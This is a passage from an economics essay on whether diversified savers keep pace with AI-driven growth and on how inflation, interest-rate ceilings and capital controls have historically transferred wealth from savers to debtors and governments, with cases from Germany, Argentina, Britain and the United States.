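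The loss in the first case is relative, and the holder could have avoided it by spending less. Let *R* be the real return, *g* the growth of the economy and *s* the part of their wealth that owners spend each year. If total wealth grows as fast as the economy, the owners' share of it changes each year by a factor of

(1 + *R* − *s*) / (1 + *g*)

Diversified investors keep pace if the share of their wealth they spend each year, *s*, is no more than their rate of return minus the growth rate, *R* − *g*. In the United States in the twentieth century, they could spend up to 3.4 percent of their wealth a year and still keep pace.

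Future owners may have less room to spend. Cornell (2010), in *Economic Growth and Equity Investing*, concludes from growth theory that investors should expect long-run real returns of no more than about 4 percent a year. If the economy grew by 3 percent a year, investors who wanted to keep pace could spend at most about 1 percent of their capital annually. That would be hard for a retired person, and harder still for a whole population that lived on its capital.

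Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year, while an index fund returns 25 percent because it doesn't hold the newest firms. Even if the fund's investors spend nothing, their share of the economy falls by about 4 percent a year and halves in roughly 18 years. By then they are about 50 times richer. Millidge's forecast that people will live very well while owning less and less of the economy is therefore compatible with a good stock market.

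Investors may earn higher returns for bearing the risk that new firms will displace old ones. Gârleanu and colleagues estimate that compensation for this risk made up about a third of the extra return on American shares over safe assets from 1966 to 2012. If investors had not minded the risk, they would have paid more for shares and earned lower returns.

### Whether landowners could have kept up

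One reply to Millidge's parallel with Europe's landed aristocracy is that the landowners were bad investors. Factories, canals and railways needed a lot of money, which landowners could have raised by selling or mortgaging their land. Millidge considers this but doubts that they could have spread their money widely enough.

The historian W. D. Rubinstein studied the estates that rich people left at death and found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very wealthy until about 1880. By then Britain had had steam-powered factories for nearly a century. Farmland had long been shrinking as a share of national wealth, so landowners as a class were already becoming poorer relative to others, but the richest of them were still among the richest people in Britain.

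Owning land can help an investor keep pace with new firms, because new industries need land too. Gârleanu and Panageas (2025), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, argue that property is a good protection against displacement because young and old firms can both use it. British landowners generally owned the coal under their fields and collected a royalty on every ton. The Duke of Bridgewater also built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, which made him one of the richest men in the country. The Grosvenor family built over its fields on the edge of London and still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia.

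Owners of ordinary farmland were less lucky. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain, and English farm rents fell by roughly a quarter in twenty years. Industrialisation therefore hurt these landowners through lower wheat prices rather than through the rise of factory owners. Parliament also introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 percent, which had risen to 40 percent by 1919. Part of the aristocracy's decline was thus the result of political decisions, and better investments would not have prevented it.

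Two famous families are weak evidence of how the typical landowner who moved into industry or finance fared, since those who bought into failed mines and railways are easier to forget. A more basic problem with the parallel is that most aristocrats held one kind of asset in one place, so their fate is evidence about people who don't diversify. An index fund holder is diversified, and would have owned some of the railways.

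Millidge's stronger point is that some of the best new firms hardly need investors. This fits the internet companies whose founders kept large stakes because a successful website or app cost so little to build. Leading AI companies, by contrast, have needed a lot of outside money. Anthropic had to raise so much to pay for computing power that its co-founders have kept only about 9 percent of the company. Outside investors got most of the gain, but few members of the public could invest.

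### Who owned the AI companies before they listed

Amazon was worth less than half a billion dollars when it went public in 1997, so anyone with a brokerage account could share in almost all of its later growth. But SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI grew enormous on money from private investors, as Fortune (2026) reported shortly after SpaceX listed.

Private investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. It joined the stock market in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). That is a 24-fold rise in 20 months, but some of it was money from new investors, so each share gained less. People who got shares at the offer price made 17 percent on the first day. Up to a fifth of the offering was set aside for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*,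 2026), which comes to about 1 percent of the company. Everyone else had to buy in the market, where the price briefly passed $111 (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026).

OpenAI, which is still private, is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, two and a half times its October 2025 valuation, and plans to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company had hoped for at least $1.4 trillion in September but found too little interest. Private investors bear such disappointments too, and many start-ups fail before listing, with little public notice.

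The public also had some indirect access to private companies. Trammell and Patel point out that listed companies can own parts of private ones. Through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, for example, a fund with 1 percent of Microsoft owns about 0.27 percent of OpenAI. Pension funds were also among the private investors. But neither route is much use to the 42 percent of Americans who own no shares of any kind.

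#### Why companies stay private

Trammell and Patel expect private ownership to keep growing. More and more of a company's value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily judge, and publishing the details would help competitors. A large investor can send experts to examine the technology in confidence, but small investors can't, so they will pay less for the same share. The main benefit of listing is access to a bigger pool of money, and that benefit shrinks as wealth becomes concentrated. If a few people owned nearly everything, hardly any company would go public to raise the little money everyone else could invest.

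The listings of 2026 are evidence against this, at least for now. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Computing power is so expensive that even very rich private backers may not be able to pay for enough of it. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could help small investors by making technology easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. They also suggest that governments could make it easier to go public, or harder to stay private.

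#### How quickly index funds can buy

Several index providers now admit very large newly listed companies quickly. The Russell 1000 can add one after five trading days and the Nasdaq-100 after 15, according to a bulletin from the investment adviser World Advisors. Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* explains that the company must rank among the Nasdaq-100's 40 largest members to qualify. The S&P 500 still requires 12 months of trading and a record of profits. SpaceX can't join it before June 2027, and Anthropic can't join before November 2027, or later if it keeps losing money.

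A shorter wait gives savers more of a company's later growth, but it can also make their funds buy during the initial excitement. It doesn't give them any of the growth from before the listing. SpaceX listed at $1.75 trillion, so it and Anthropic together added about $3.25 trillion to the market. If $1.2 trillion of buybacks is 2 to 3 percent of the American market, the two companies increased its size by between 5 and 8 percent. By Bernstein and Arnott's second measure, the two listings equal more than two years of dilution, before counting buybacks.

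#### Whether listed AI shares can make up for it

A saver who can't buy shares in private AI companies could hold extra shares in listed ones. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models this as insurance. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline.) In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, leaving them 25 percent worse off. These households can't buy the founders' shares, so they bid up listed AI stocks, which cover only part of the loss. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, investors pay roughly twice as much for each dollar of dividends from AI stocks as from other stocks.

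Investing in private markets doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the model of Gârleanu and Panageas, a few new firms make nearly all the money, and each private-equity fund holds only some of the new firms, so an investor may pay for access and still miss those few. Consistent with this, American public pension plans have had much more varied results from private equity and similar investments than from listed shares.

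#### Brian Albrecht's reply

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital will earn such high returns for so long. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he replies to Trammell and Patel that each extra machine eventually adds less value, and that rapid progress quickly makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return for waiting, people will stop adding to the stock of hardware once it earns less than 33 percent a year.

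Albrecht doesn't discuss who can invest in private companies, but the argument implies that passive owners who spend modestly can keep pace if growth slows while savers still earn 3 to 5 percent after depreciation. *R* would then be above *g* again. On Trammell and Patel's assumptions, an index investor could also keep pace by reinvesting enough, provided the fund earned as much as private investors did. In both cases, passive owners could fall behind if public returns stayed below private returns.

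Obsolescence could widen that difference, because established companies own older machines than new ones do. Bernstein and Arnott warned in 2003 that very fast technological change might affect shareholders much as war had, by destroying the value of existing factories and leaving most of the recovery to the owners of new ones. Over 30 years at the average rates, dividends per share fell relative to the economy to about 51 percent of their former size in the countries with little war damage, and to about 30 percent in the war-damaged countries. Some shareholders in the war-damaged countries had also lost money to confiscation and inflation, however, which new technology need not cause.

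## How much inflation takes from savers, and from which savers

Inflation can hurt shareholders, but it most reliably hurts people who hold nominal claims, such as deposits and bonds, and benefits their debtors. Suppose Karim lends a neighbour $10,000, and prices and wages both double before the neighbour repays. Repaying the loan then takes half as much work as either of them expected.

The neighbour gains what Karim loses. In *Inflation as a Redistribution Shock*, the economists Doepke and Schneider treat this transfer as zero-sum but find that it can still change a country's output. Borrowers are younger on average than lenders, and in a model of the American economy the transfer makes people work less and save more overall.

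### Why surprises do the most harm

Lenders who expect inflation ask for more interest to make up for it. Someone who wants to gain 2 percent a year in purchasing power and expects prices to rise by 3 percent will lend at about 5 percent. If prices rise by 8 percent instead, the lender loses almost 3 percent a year in purchasing power. As long as no legal ceiling stops interest rates from rising, the loss therefore depends mainly on how far inflation exceeds what people expected when they lent.

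Even expected inflation lowers the real return of savers who pay tax on their interest. With no inflation, a saver who earns 2 percent interest and pays a 30 percent tax on it keeps 1.4 percent. With 3 percent inflation and a 5 percent interest rate, the same tax takes 1.5 points and inflation takes 3, which leaves 0.5 percent.

The length of the loan matters too. A lender who gets the money back next year can lend it again at a higher rate, while the owner of a 30-year bond has to wait or sell at a loss. Doepke and Schneider (2006), in *Inflation and the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth*, compare two extreme cases. Suppose inflation runs Δ above expectations for *T* years. If lenders learn this at the start and adjust as soon as they can, a payment due in *n* years keeps this fraction of its value:

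exp(−Δ × min(*n*, *T*))

If inflation surprises them again every year, so that they keep lending at the old rate, every claim keeps only exp(−Δ*T*). Over ten years, the formulas give these losses:

| Payment due in | 5 extra points a year, lenders adjust | 5 extra points a year, lenders don't adjust | 25 extra points a year, lenders adjust | 25 extra points a year, lenders don't adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
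| 1 year | 5% | 39% | 22% | 92% |
| 5 years | 22% | 39% | 71% | 92% |
| 10 years or more | 39% | 39% | 92% | 92% |

Short loans protect lenders well against moderate inflation if the lenders notice it. They help much less when inflation is very high, because even a short loan loses much of its value before it comes due.

### How a state earns revenue by issuing money

A government can also pay its bills with newly created money. Economists call the revenue seigniorage, and the people who hold the existing money bear the cost, because each note buys less. The yearly revenue is roughly

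growth rate of money × real value of the money people hold

If people hold cash worth 5 percent of national income and the state increases the supply by 10 percent, it gains about 0.5 percent of national income. But people hold less cash when it loses value quickly. If the state doubled the supply every year and people cut their holdings to 0.4 percent of national income, the state would gain only 0.4 percent.

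Cash is a small part of what savers own, so a government with large debts can usually gain more from the fall in the real value of those debts than from seigniorage, the revenue from creating money. Doepke and Schneider cite research on currency crises in three middle-income countries, where governments gained more from the fall in the value of their debt than from seigniorage.

### Winners and losers in the United States

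Doepke and Schneider combined household surveys with national accounts to find out who owed fixed sums to whom, including debts people held indirectly through funds and companies. In their main scenario, American inflation runs five percentage points above expectations for ten years, much as it did in the 1970s.

On the figures for 1989, the households on the losing side would lose between 5.7 and 15.2 percent of a year's GDP. The lower figure assumes that lenders adjust at once and the higher one that they never do. The government would gain between 5.2 and 13 percent of GDP. This is how several groups would fare, as a percentage of their average net worth:

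| Group in 1989 | Lenders adjust at once | Lenders never adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Middle class, 35 or younger | +18.9% | +44.9% |
| Poor, over 75 | −1.0% | −10.4% |
| Middle class, over 75 | −2.6% | −15.0% |
| Rich, over 75 | −4.7% | −10.8% |

The rich here are the wealthiest tenth of each age group, and the poor are the fifth of households with the lowest incomes. Young middle-class families gain so much because they have large fixed-rate mortgages. Older middle-class people keep much of their money in deposits, so they lose heavily only if the interest on them fails to catch up with inflation. Older rich people own more long-term bonds, which lose value even if everyone expects the inflation once it is first announced.

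The wealthiest tenth of households bear about two-thirds of household losses in dollars. Small savers bear less of the total, at least in the United States, because the poor have few savings and many people in the middle owe more than they have lent. Inflation could still be a disaster for an old person of modest means. It would cause losses for 84 percent of households headed by someone over 75, and their average loss would be between about half a year's and one and a half years' income.

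Who loses also changes over time. By 2001, the losses of older American households in the surprise scenario had fallen by about half, partly because these households owned more shares and had more mortgage debt. Foreigners had bought a lot of American bonds. In 2004 they stood to lose between 6.9 and 12 percent of American GDP, and they could not vote against the government that would gain from their losses.

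These estimates cover only the change in the value of fixed claims. The government might use its gain to cut taxes or raise pensions, which would return some of the money to the losers. On the other hand, Doepke and Schneider count traditional pension funds as the employer's property, so their household figures leave out the loss to a retiree whose monthly pension is fixed in dollars.

### The euro area after 2021

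After the pandemic, prices in France rose by roughly 14 percent from 2021 to 2023, which most people had not expected. *Who Bears the Costs of Inflation?*, by Pallotti, Paz-Pardo and colleagues, estimates that the surge cost the average household 3 percent of its 2021–22 income in France and 8 percent in Italy. Some elderly people lost up to 20 percent, while roughly half of those aged 25 to 44 gained.

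This age pattern is close to what Doepke and Schneider had predicted for the United States. According to SUERF's *The unequal impact of the 2021-22 inflation surge on euro area households*, a policy brief on the same research, households fared differently mainly because of how much money they had lent or borrowed at fixed values. Losses differed little between high and low spenders. The poor spend a larger share of their budget on food and energy, which became much more expensive, but many also paid rents that rose slowly.

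Some of this loss came from incomes rising more slowly than prices, rather than from savings. Wages in most countries and groups grew by less than 3 percent over the two years, and pensions grew only slightly more. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, estimates that this lag cost the median household 4 percent of its income. People with no savings could therefore lose too, and someone with a job and a large deposit could lose on both wages and savings.

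### How much American debt inflation could remove

A common rule of thumb can exaggerate how much a government gains from inflation. It multiplies a country's debt by the debt's average maturity to estimate how much one extra percentage point of permanent inflation would remove. In 2017, American federal debt was 103.6 percent of GDP and had an average maturity of 5.8 years, so by this rule the extra point would remove debt worth 6 percent of GDP.

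In *Inflating Away the Public Debt?*, Hilscher, Raviv and Reis (2021) find that the actual figure is much lower. Private investors' holdings of debt without inflation protection were worth only 49.6 percent of GDP. Almost three-quarters of this debt, measured by market value, was due within five years, and as it came due the government would have to borrow again at rates that reflected the new inflation. Inflation could rise a lot later, but by then little of the existing debt would remain.

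Hilscher and colleagues used the prices of inflation options, contracts that pay out if inflation goes above or below a set level, to estimate how much investors expected inflation to reduce the debt. The prices implied a 47 percent chance of a reduction of at least 1 percent of GDP, a 5.5 percent chance of one above 3 percent, and a 0.3 percent chance of one above 4 percent. Foreigners would bear most of the loss. For inflation to reduce the debt by 10 percent of GDP, the whole range of expected inflation would have to rise permanently by 6.5 percentage points, which Hilscher and colleagues called "literally incredible."

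The study came out in February 2021, before American inflation rose to 9.1 percent in June 2022 and fell to about 3 percent within a year. By the end of 2023, consumer prices were about 11 percent higher than they would have been after three years of 2 percent inflation. If investors had priced in none of this, a stock of debt like that of 2017 would have lost almost 5 percent of GDP in real value. The loss was smaller on debt that came due during those years, because investors could lend the money again at higher rates. Option prices measure only what investors expect, and investors had underestimated this risk.

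In *Inflating away our troubles?*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, the economist John Cochrane (2017) agrees that a little inflation would probably not help much with American debt. But he warns that a rise in interest rates could set off a debt crisis, which would cause a lot of inflation.

A government can also take much more if it prevents savers from moving their money. Hilscher and colleagues consider a government that repays bondholders with central bank deposits that pay no interest and that they must keep for ten years. This in effect turns short-term debt into long-term debt. A lasting rise in inflation that would otherwise take 2.3 percent of GDP from bondholders would then take 18.7 percent.

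### Germany from 1914 to 1923

Germans had little reason to fear inflation before the First World War. Prices had risen an average of 0.7 percent a year since unification in 1871. They then rose 2.4-fold during the war and another 30-fold between the armistice of November 1918 and June 1922, according to Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues (2024), in *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation*. By then, a bond bought in 1914 had lost almost 99 percent of its purchasing power.

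The hyperinflation that people remember, in which prices rose by more than 50 percent a month, began only in July 1922. By then, people who had lent before the war had already lost most of the real value of their loans.

Most of the earlier inflation came as a surprise. Until June 1922, the prices traders agreed for exchanging marks for pounds a month later did not imply a sharp fall in the mark. Companies could still sell long-term bonds at fixed rates in 1919 and 1920. Keynes bet that the mark would fall and lost £20,000, because foreign speculators who expected it to recover kept its price up. Some borrowers even repaid their loans early in 1922, thinking that marks would never be so cheap again.

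Companies were among the biggest winners. Brunnermeier and colleagues studied the accounts of about 700 of them and found that debt financed 43 percent of the average company's assets in 1917. By 1922 inflation had wiped out nearly all of that debt. Bankruptcies fell, and the most indebted companies took on more workers than similar companies with less debt. Output per person rose 20 percent from 1919 to 1922, while many other industrial economies were shrinking. The boom ended with the hyperinflation and the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, and unemployment reached almost 30 percent in 1923.

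The state also gained as a debtor, but eventually it was creating money in desperation to pay for current spending. According to *Inflation, 1914-1923* in the Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, a historical encyclopedia of Bavaria, taxes covered just 1 percent of the Reich's spending in October 1923. People exchanged every mark for goods as quickly as they could, which made prices rise faster still.

#### What the law gave back

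German courts had long held that debtors could repay their debts at face value in marks, however little the mark was worth. In November 1923 the country's highest civil court rejected this for mortgages, ruling that repayment in worthless paper marks was contrary to good faith. Creditors could now hope to recover some of their money, and the government had to decide how much.

Time's *GERMANY*, a press report from the period, describes a plan to restore private bonds and mortgages to 10 percent of their gold value, with part of that going to the state as an "inflation tax." The government would suspend payments on its own debt at least until Germany had finished paying reparations. A decree of February 1924 raised the private figure to 15 percent. Savers' associations thought this far too little, and the nationalist party DNVP won many of their votes by promising more. It then joined the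 government that passed two laws in July 1925 with much more modest terms:

| Type of claim | Part of the original gold value restored |
|---|---|
| Mortgages | 25% |
| Company bonds | 15% |
| Savings bank deposits | At least 12.5% |
| Government bonds held since before July 1920 | 12.5%, paid over 30 years |
| Government bonds bought later | 2.5%, with no interest until reparations ended |
| Ordinary bank accounts | Nothing |

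Even borrowers who had repaid their mortgages in nearly worthless marks since mid-June 1922 owed part of the debt again. A claim eroded by inflation can thus regain some value if its owners have enough votes or a sympathetic court. But most mortgage lenders could not demand repayment before 1932, and the state was least generous with its own debts. Many savers felt cheated by both the inflation and the repayment terms, and some founded a party in 1926 to demand better ones.

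### Whether shares and land protect savers

Shareholders of a company in debt should gain from surprise inflation. By Doepke and Schneider's figures, American shareholders stood to gain between 9 and 13 percent of GDP this way in most years after 1970. German companies did make this kind of gain, yet their shares did very badly.

The official German share index stood at about 36 percent of its 1913 level in January 1924, after the currency had stabilized, and at 18 percent that June. A mortgage lender who waited for the 1925 law got back 25 percent, so on prices alone the average shareholder had not clearly done better. But shareholders could sell at any time during the worst years, and prices recovered strongly later in the decade.

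One reason for the poor result is that shareholders did not receive the money companies saved on interest. Brunnermeier and colleagues find that heavily indebted companies kept it instead of raising dividends. Their shares did return about 10 percent a year more than those of companies with little debt, but investors were slow to recognise the benefit. Many boards also issued shares with extra votes to friendly holders, supposedly to keep out foreign buyers, which reduced ordinary shareholders' influence. Some savers never bought shares at all, and clients of one large German bank bought fewer in places where prices rose faster, probably because they still measured their wealth in marks rather than in what those marks could buy.

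In the United States since 1970, share prices have also tended to be low when inflation was high, though the pattern has been less extreme. The ECB found that changes in the real value of houses and shares had only a small effect on euro-area households in 2021–22.

Owners of land and houses who have a mortgage also gain from inflation, because it reduces the real value of their debt. During the hyperinflation, German farmers paid off their debts with the price of a few eggs. But the state could still reduce the value of a building without taking ownership of it. Rent controls left landlords with almost no real income during the hyperinflation, and from 1924 the government taxed house owners to recover some of what they had gained when inflation wiped out their mortgages. Land protects its owners against a falling currency, but it is easy to tax because they can't easily hide it or move it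 abroad.

### Bonds linked to an official index

The most direct protection is a bond whose payments rise with prices. The United States has sold such bonds since 1997. If a bond starts at $1,000 and the consumer price index rises by 10 percent, the government owes the holder $1,100 and pays interest on the larger sum. Surprise inflation then transfers nothing from the holder to the government, as long as the index is accurate and up to date.

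Argentina issued many inflation-linked bonds when it restructured its debt in 2005. Early in 2007 the government replaced the official who ran the consumer price index, and the published inflation rate soon fell well below the rate shoppers experienced. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that they rose by about 20 percent a year between late 2007 and early 2011, while the official figure was about 8 percent. The government fined private economists who published higher estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for the quality of its data.

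At those rates, a linked bond loses a tenth of its real value each year:

1.08 / 1.20 = 0.90

After five years the holder has lost 41 percent, not counting interest, although the government has paid every peso the contract required. Investors soon noticed the false figures and paid less for the bonds, so the loss fell mainly on those who already owned them in 2007. The government saved money, though it may have cared more about hiding inflation from voters than about cheating its creditors.

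Savers can also lose when an index is changed for good reasons. British index-linked bonds follow the retail prices index, which statisticians have long considered flawed because it tends to exaggerate inflation. From 2030 the British statistics authority will calculate it the same way as another index that has usually risen about one percentage point a year more slowly. If that gap continued, a bond maturing in 2050 would repay about 18 percent less than under the old method. The government decided not to compensate holders, and in 2022 three large pension funds lost a court case against the change.

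An honest index can still arrive too late. American linked bonds use price data from about three months earlier. The delay does no harm if inflation stays the same, because old data also set the bond's starting value. If inflation speeds up, the part of the principal's real value that survives is

price rise over the three months before purchase / price rise over the three months before repayment

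where each price rise is a factor, such as 1.03 for 3 percent. Suppose prices rise by 1 percent a month when a saver buys the bond and by 50 percent a month when the government repays it. The saver keeps 1.01³ / 1.5³, or about 31 percent.

German workers dealt with the same problem by negotiating more often. Brunnermeier and colleagues find that wages rose about every nine months when inflation was near zero, and at least every 30 days once it passed 200 percent a year. Bondholders cannot renegotiate their contracts this way. During the hyperinflation, shops raised some prices weekly or more often, so a monthly index would have been out of date before it was printed.

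## How interest-rate caps and capital controls take value from savers

A legal ceiling on interest rates stops lenders from asking for a higher rate when they see inflation coming, so savers can lose purchasing power even to inflation that everybody expects.

Suppose Ana keeps $1,000 in a bank that may pay no more than 2.5 percent a year, while prices rise by 5 percent a year. After ten years, this fraction of her money's purchasing power is left:

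(1.025 / 1.05)¹⁰ = 0.79

Ana's savings have lost 21 percent of their purchasing power, though the bank has kept every promise. If a free market would have paid her 2 percent a year after inflation, she could have had $1,219 in today's money instead of $786. That $433 shortfall is about twice the purchasing power she lost.

Normally Ana would take her money elsewhere. A ceiling therefore costs savers little unless other rules make it hard to leave.

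### How governments keep savers in low-paying assets

Edward Shaw and Ronald McKinnon, two Stanford economists, introduced the term "financial repression" in 1973. They were writing about developing countries whose governments held interest rates down to make investment cheap. Both thought the policy backfired because people put less money in banks, which left banks with less to lend, and the loans tended to go to borrowers with good connections. Reinhart and Sbrancia later documented that rich countries had used the same methods for decades after the Second World War, with the government as the favoured borrower.

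Ceilings on deposit interest, such as America's Regulation Q, pushed savers toward government bonds, which paid little but often more than deposits. Some countries also capped the interest banks could charge on loans, which helped governments that borrowed directly from banks.

Governments can also make banks keep part of their deposits at the central bank without interest. If a bank must keep a fifth of its deposits there and earns 6 percent on the rest, it earns 4.8 percent overall. It then has to pay depositors less, even if no interest-rate cap applies.

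The United States also blocked some of the ways savers could avoid these losses. Americans could not own gold coins or bars from 1933 until the end of 1974. In January 1946 the Federal Reserve stopped investors from borrowing to buy shares through a broker. It could also put pressure on banks without a formal rule. In September 1966 it sent banks a letter asking them to make fewer business loans and warning that those that ignored the request might find it harder to borrow from the Federal Reserve.

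These rules had other justifications. For instance, limits on buying shares with borrowed money can make a crash less likely. Reinhart and Sbrancia point out that major financial crises were rare while the rules were in force, so savers may have gained something from them.

Rich savers could escape interest-rate ceilings more easily than poor ones. By the early 1960s, American savings institutions not covered by Regulation Q's ceilings on deposit rates were paying more than banks, and in 1966 the authorities extended the ceilings to them. In 1970 the Treasury raised the minimum Treasury bill purchase from $1,000 to $10,000, which kept small savers from moving their deposits into bills. Regulators also began to exempt deposits of $100,000 or more from the ceilings.

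Money market funds eventually undermined the interest-rate ceilings by pooling small savings to buy Treasury bills and large deposits. Their assets grew from under $4 billion in 1977 to about $220 billion in 1982. In 1980 Congress voted to phase out most of the ceilings by 1986.

### Leaving at a price: the 1951 bond exchange

A government can also discourage savers from selling its bonds without forbidding sales. The US Treasury did this in 1951 with an exchange offer that one of its officials described as an attempt to lock up long-term bonds.

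The Federal Reserve supported bond prices, so bondholders could always sell without losing dollars. President Truman thought it immoral to let bonds that the government had sold to its citizens fall in price. But the Federal Reserve created new money to buy the bonds, and from December 1950 to February 1951 consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 21 percent, which reduced what bondholders' dollars could buy.

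Insurance companies, which owned many of the bonds, had good reason to sell before the support ended. In a press release that March, the U.S. Treasury (1951) said it wanted long-term investors to keep their bonds so that fewer bonds would be turned into new money. The exchange was therefore meant to limit inflation, which could help savers.

Holders could not sell the new 2.75 percent bonds directly, but the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Bulletin* (1951) shows that they could exchange the bonds for five-year notes that paid 1.5 percent and then sell the notes.

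If market rates stayed at 2.5 percent, an investor who left this way would lose about 5 percent of the bond's face value, because buyers would pay less for a note with such a low rate. If market rates jumped to 4 percent, the loss would be about 11 percent, compared with about 21 percent for someone who had kept the old 2.5 percent bond, due in 1972, and sold it at that point. Investors in the new bond therefore lost money if they left early but were partly protected against a steep rise in interest rates. Since American rates rose for most of the next thirty years, the new bond was a better bargain than the official's description suggests, though inflation reduced the value of both bonds.

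### What twelve governments saved

Reinhart and Sbrancia estimated how much governments gained from low interest rates in twelve countries, mostly between 1945 and 1980. They calculated the average interest rate on each government's domestic debt, weighting each type of bond or loan by its share of the total, and adjusted it for consumer price inflation. Price controls hid some of the inflation of the 1940s, so savers' early losses were probably larger than estimated.

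When the real rate was negative, they multiplied it by the size of the debt to find how much debt had disappeared in real terms, which is the amount the government's lenders lost outright. They also estimated how much less each government paid its lenders than it would have paid at a real rate of 1, 2 or 3 percent.

| Country, 1945–1980 | Years with a negative real rate | Average real rate | Interest saved per year, as a share of GDP |
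|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | −0.3% | 1.0–2.1% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | −1.7% | 2.9–5.3% |
| Australia | 44% | −1.2% | 1.2–2.2% |
| Italy | 56% | −4.6% | 1.9–2.4% |
| South Africa | 39% | −0.4% | 0.7–1.6% |
| Argentina | 94% | −21.5% | 3.1–3.5% |

The lower savings figure assumes a free-market real rate of 1 percent, and the higher one assumes 3 percent. Reinhart and Sbrancia estimate that the average saving across all twelve countries was about 1 to 5 percent of GDP a year. Only Belgium had a positive average real rate, at 0.5 percent.

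For the United States, the higher estimate adds up to 76 percent of a year's GDP over the 36 years. Because the country's real rate averaged only slightly below zero, most of that sum is interest that lenders would have earned in a free market, rather than purchasing power they lost.

British history gives some idea of how much difference this made. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain took more than 40 years to reduce its public debt from 260 percent of GDP to about 100 percent. After the Second World War, it achieved a similar reduction in 20 years. The economy grew by about 2.5 percent a year in both periods, so Reinhart and Sbrancia conclude that faster growth cannot explain the difference. In the nineteenth century, prices were stable and investors were free to send their money abroad.

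Governments' gains depended on the size of their debt as well as on the interest rate. In the countries with large war debts, negative real rates removed debt worth an average of 6.8 percent of GDP a year from 1945 to 1956, but only 1 percent a year from 1969 to 1980. The later gains were smaller because there was much less debt for inflation to reduce by the 1970s, even though real rates in the United States were negative more often, in 75 percent of years compared with 58 percent in the earlier period.

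### How much was surprise inflation

Surprise inflation would have hurt lenders even without a ceiling. To separate the two effects, let *f* be the free-market interest rate, *i* the rate the government actually pays, *e* the inflation that people expect and π the inflation that occurs. For each dollar of debt, the government saves

(*f* − *i*) / (1 + *e*) + [(1 + *i*) / (1 + *e*)] × (π − *e*) / (1 + π)

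The government's saving on its debt has two parts, one from repression and the other from surprise inflation. Suppose the free-market interest rate is 5 percent but the government pays 2.5 percent, and inflation is 5 percent when people expected 3 percent. On $100 of debt, the government saves about $2.40 through repression and $1.90 through surprise inflation.

Because nobody knows exactly how much inflation people expected, Reinhart and Sbrancia estimated it statistically and counted a year as a surprise if actual inflation was far above the estimate. Only 17 to 42 percent of the years with negative real rates were surprise years, depending on how they measured the uncertainty. They conclude that repression mattered more than surprises, except in the 1970s.

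But this test counts years, not the size of the losses. If lenders lose 1 percent in each of nine ordinary years and 14 percent in one year of surprise inflation, that one year makes up a tenth of the period but about 60 percent of the loss. The test also leaves out smaller surprises that could add up over time.

Acalin and Ball (2023), in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, find that much of the American gain came in a few years. They estimate that the real interest rate the government paid was about 13 percentage points lower in 1947, and 8 points lower in 1951, than it would have been without bond-price support and surprise inflation. By 1951 the debt was smaller by more than 20 percent of GDP than it would otherwise have been.

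American public debt fell from 106 percent of GDP in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974. Acalin and Ball estimate that it would have fallen only to 51 percent without the price support and surprise inflation. They do not try to divide the difference between the two causes, because there are no records of what long-term inflation people expected in the early 1940s, and wartime price controls make those expectations hard to guess.

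### Why the free-market rate is so hard to know

Raising the assumed free-market interest rate from 1 to 3 percent after inflation doubles the estimated saving for the United States. It makes much less difference for Argentina, where the actual rate was so low that almost any market rate would have been far above it.

One possible guide to the interest rate a government would pay without a cap is the rate it pays when it borrows abroad, where it can't impose one. Some economists have used this measure for the 1970s and 1980s. It doesn't work for the years just after the Second World War, when many governments had no foreign debt and nearly all countries had similar controls.

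Acalin and Ball instead looked at the real rates that American lenders could expect from 1952 to 1961, after the price support had ended, which ranged from 1.7 percent on one-year debt to 2.7 percent on thirty-year debt. These rates are more realistic than a round number, but Regulation Q and the gold ban were still in force. If those rules also held down the government's borrowing costs, the free-market rate was higher and savers lost more.

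A negative real rate can also occur in a free market. In a deep recession, people may want to save much more than businesses want to borrow, so savers compete for safe assets and accept very low returns. One estimate that Reinhart and Sbrancia cite puts the natural real interest rate in the United States below zero from late 2012 to the end of 2013. Savers who lost purchasing power in those years may still have earned no less than they would have in a free market.

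### Why Argentina gained little more than Britain

In years of negative real interest rates, Argentina and Britain wiped out similar amounts of debt, about 3.1 and 3.3 percent of GDP a year, even though the average real rate was −21.5 percent in Argentina and −1.7 percent in Britain. Argentina had 34 such years and Britain had 24, so over the whole period Argentina gained about a third more from its savers relative to GDP.

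Argentina gained so little because its savers had largely stopped lending to the government. The table shows roughly how little they lent, since raising the assumed market rate by two percentage points increases the government's estimated interest saving by 2 percent of its debt. That increase is 2.4 percent of GDP for Britain but only 0.4 percent for Argentina, which implies average debts of around 120 and 20 percent of GDP respectively.

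At the end of the war, nearly all of Argentina's public debt was domestic. By the early 1980s less than half was, because the government had to borrow abroad in foreign currencies. It could not inflate those debts away, and in 1982 it defaulted on them.

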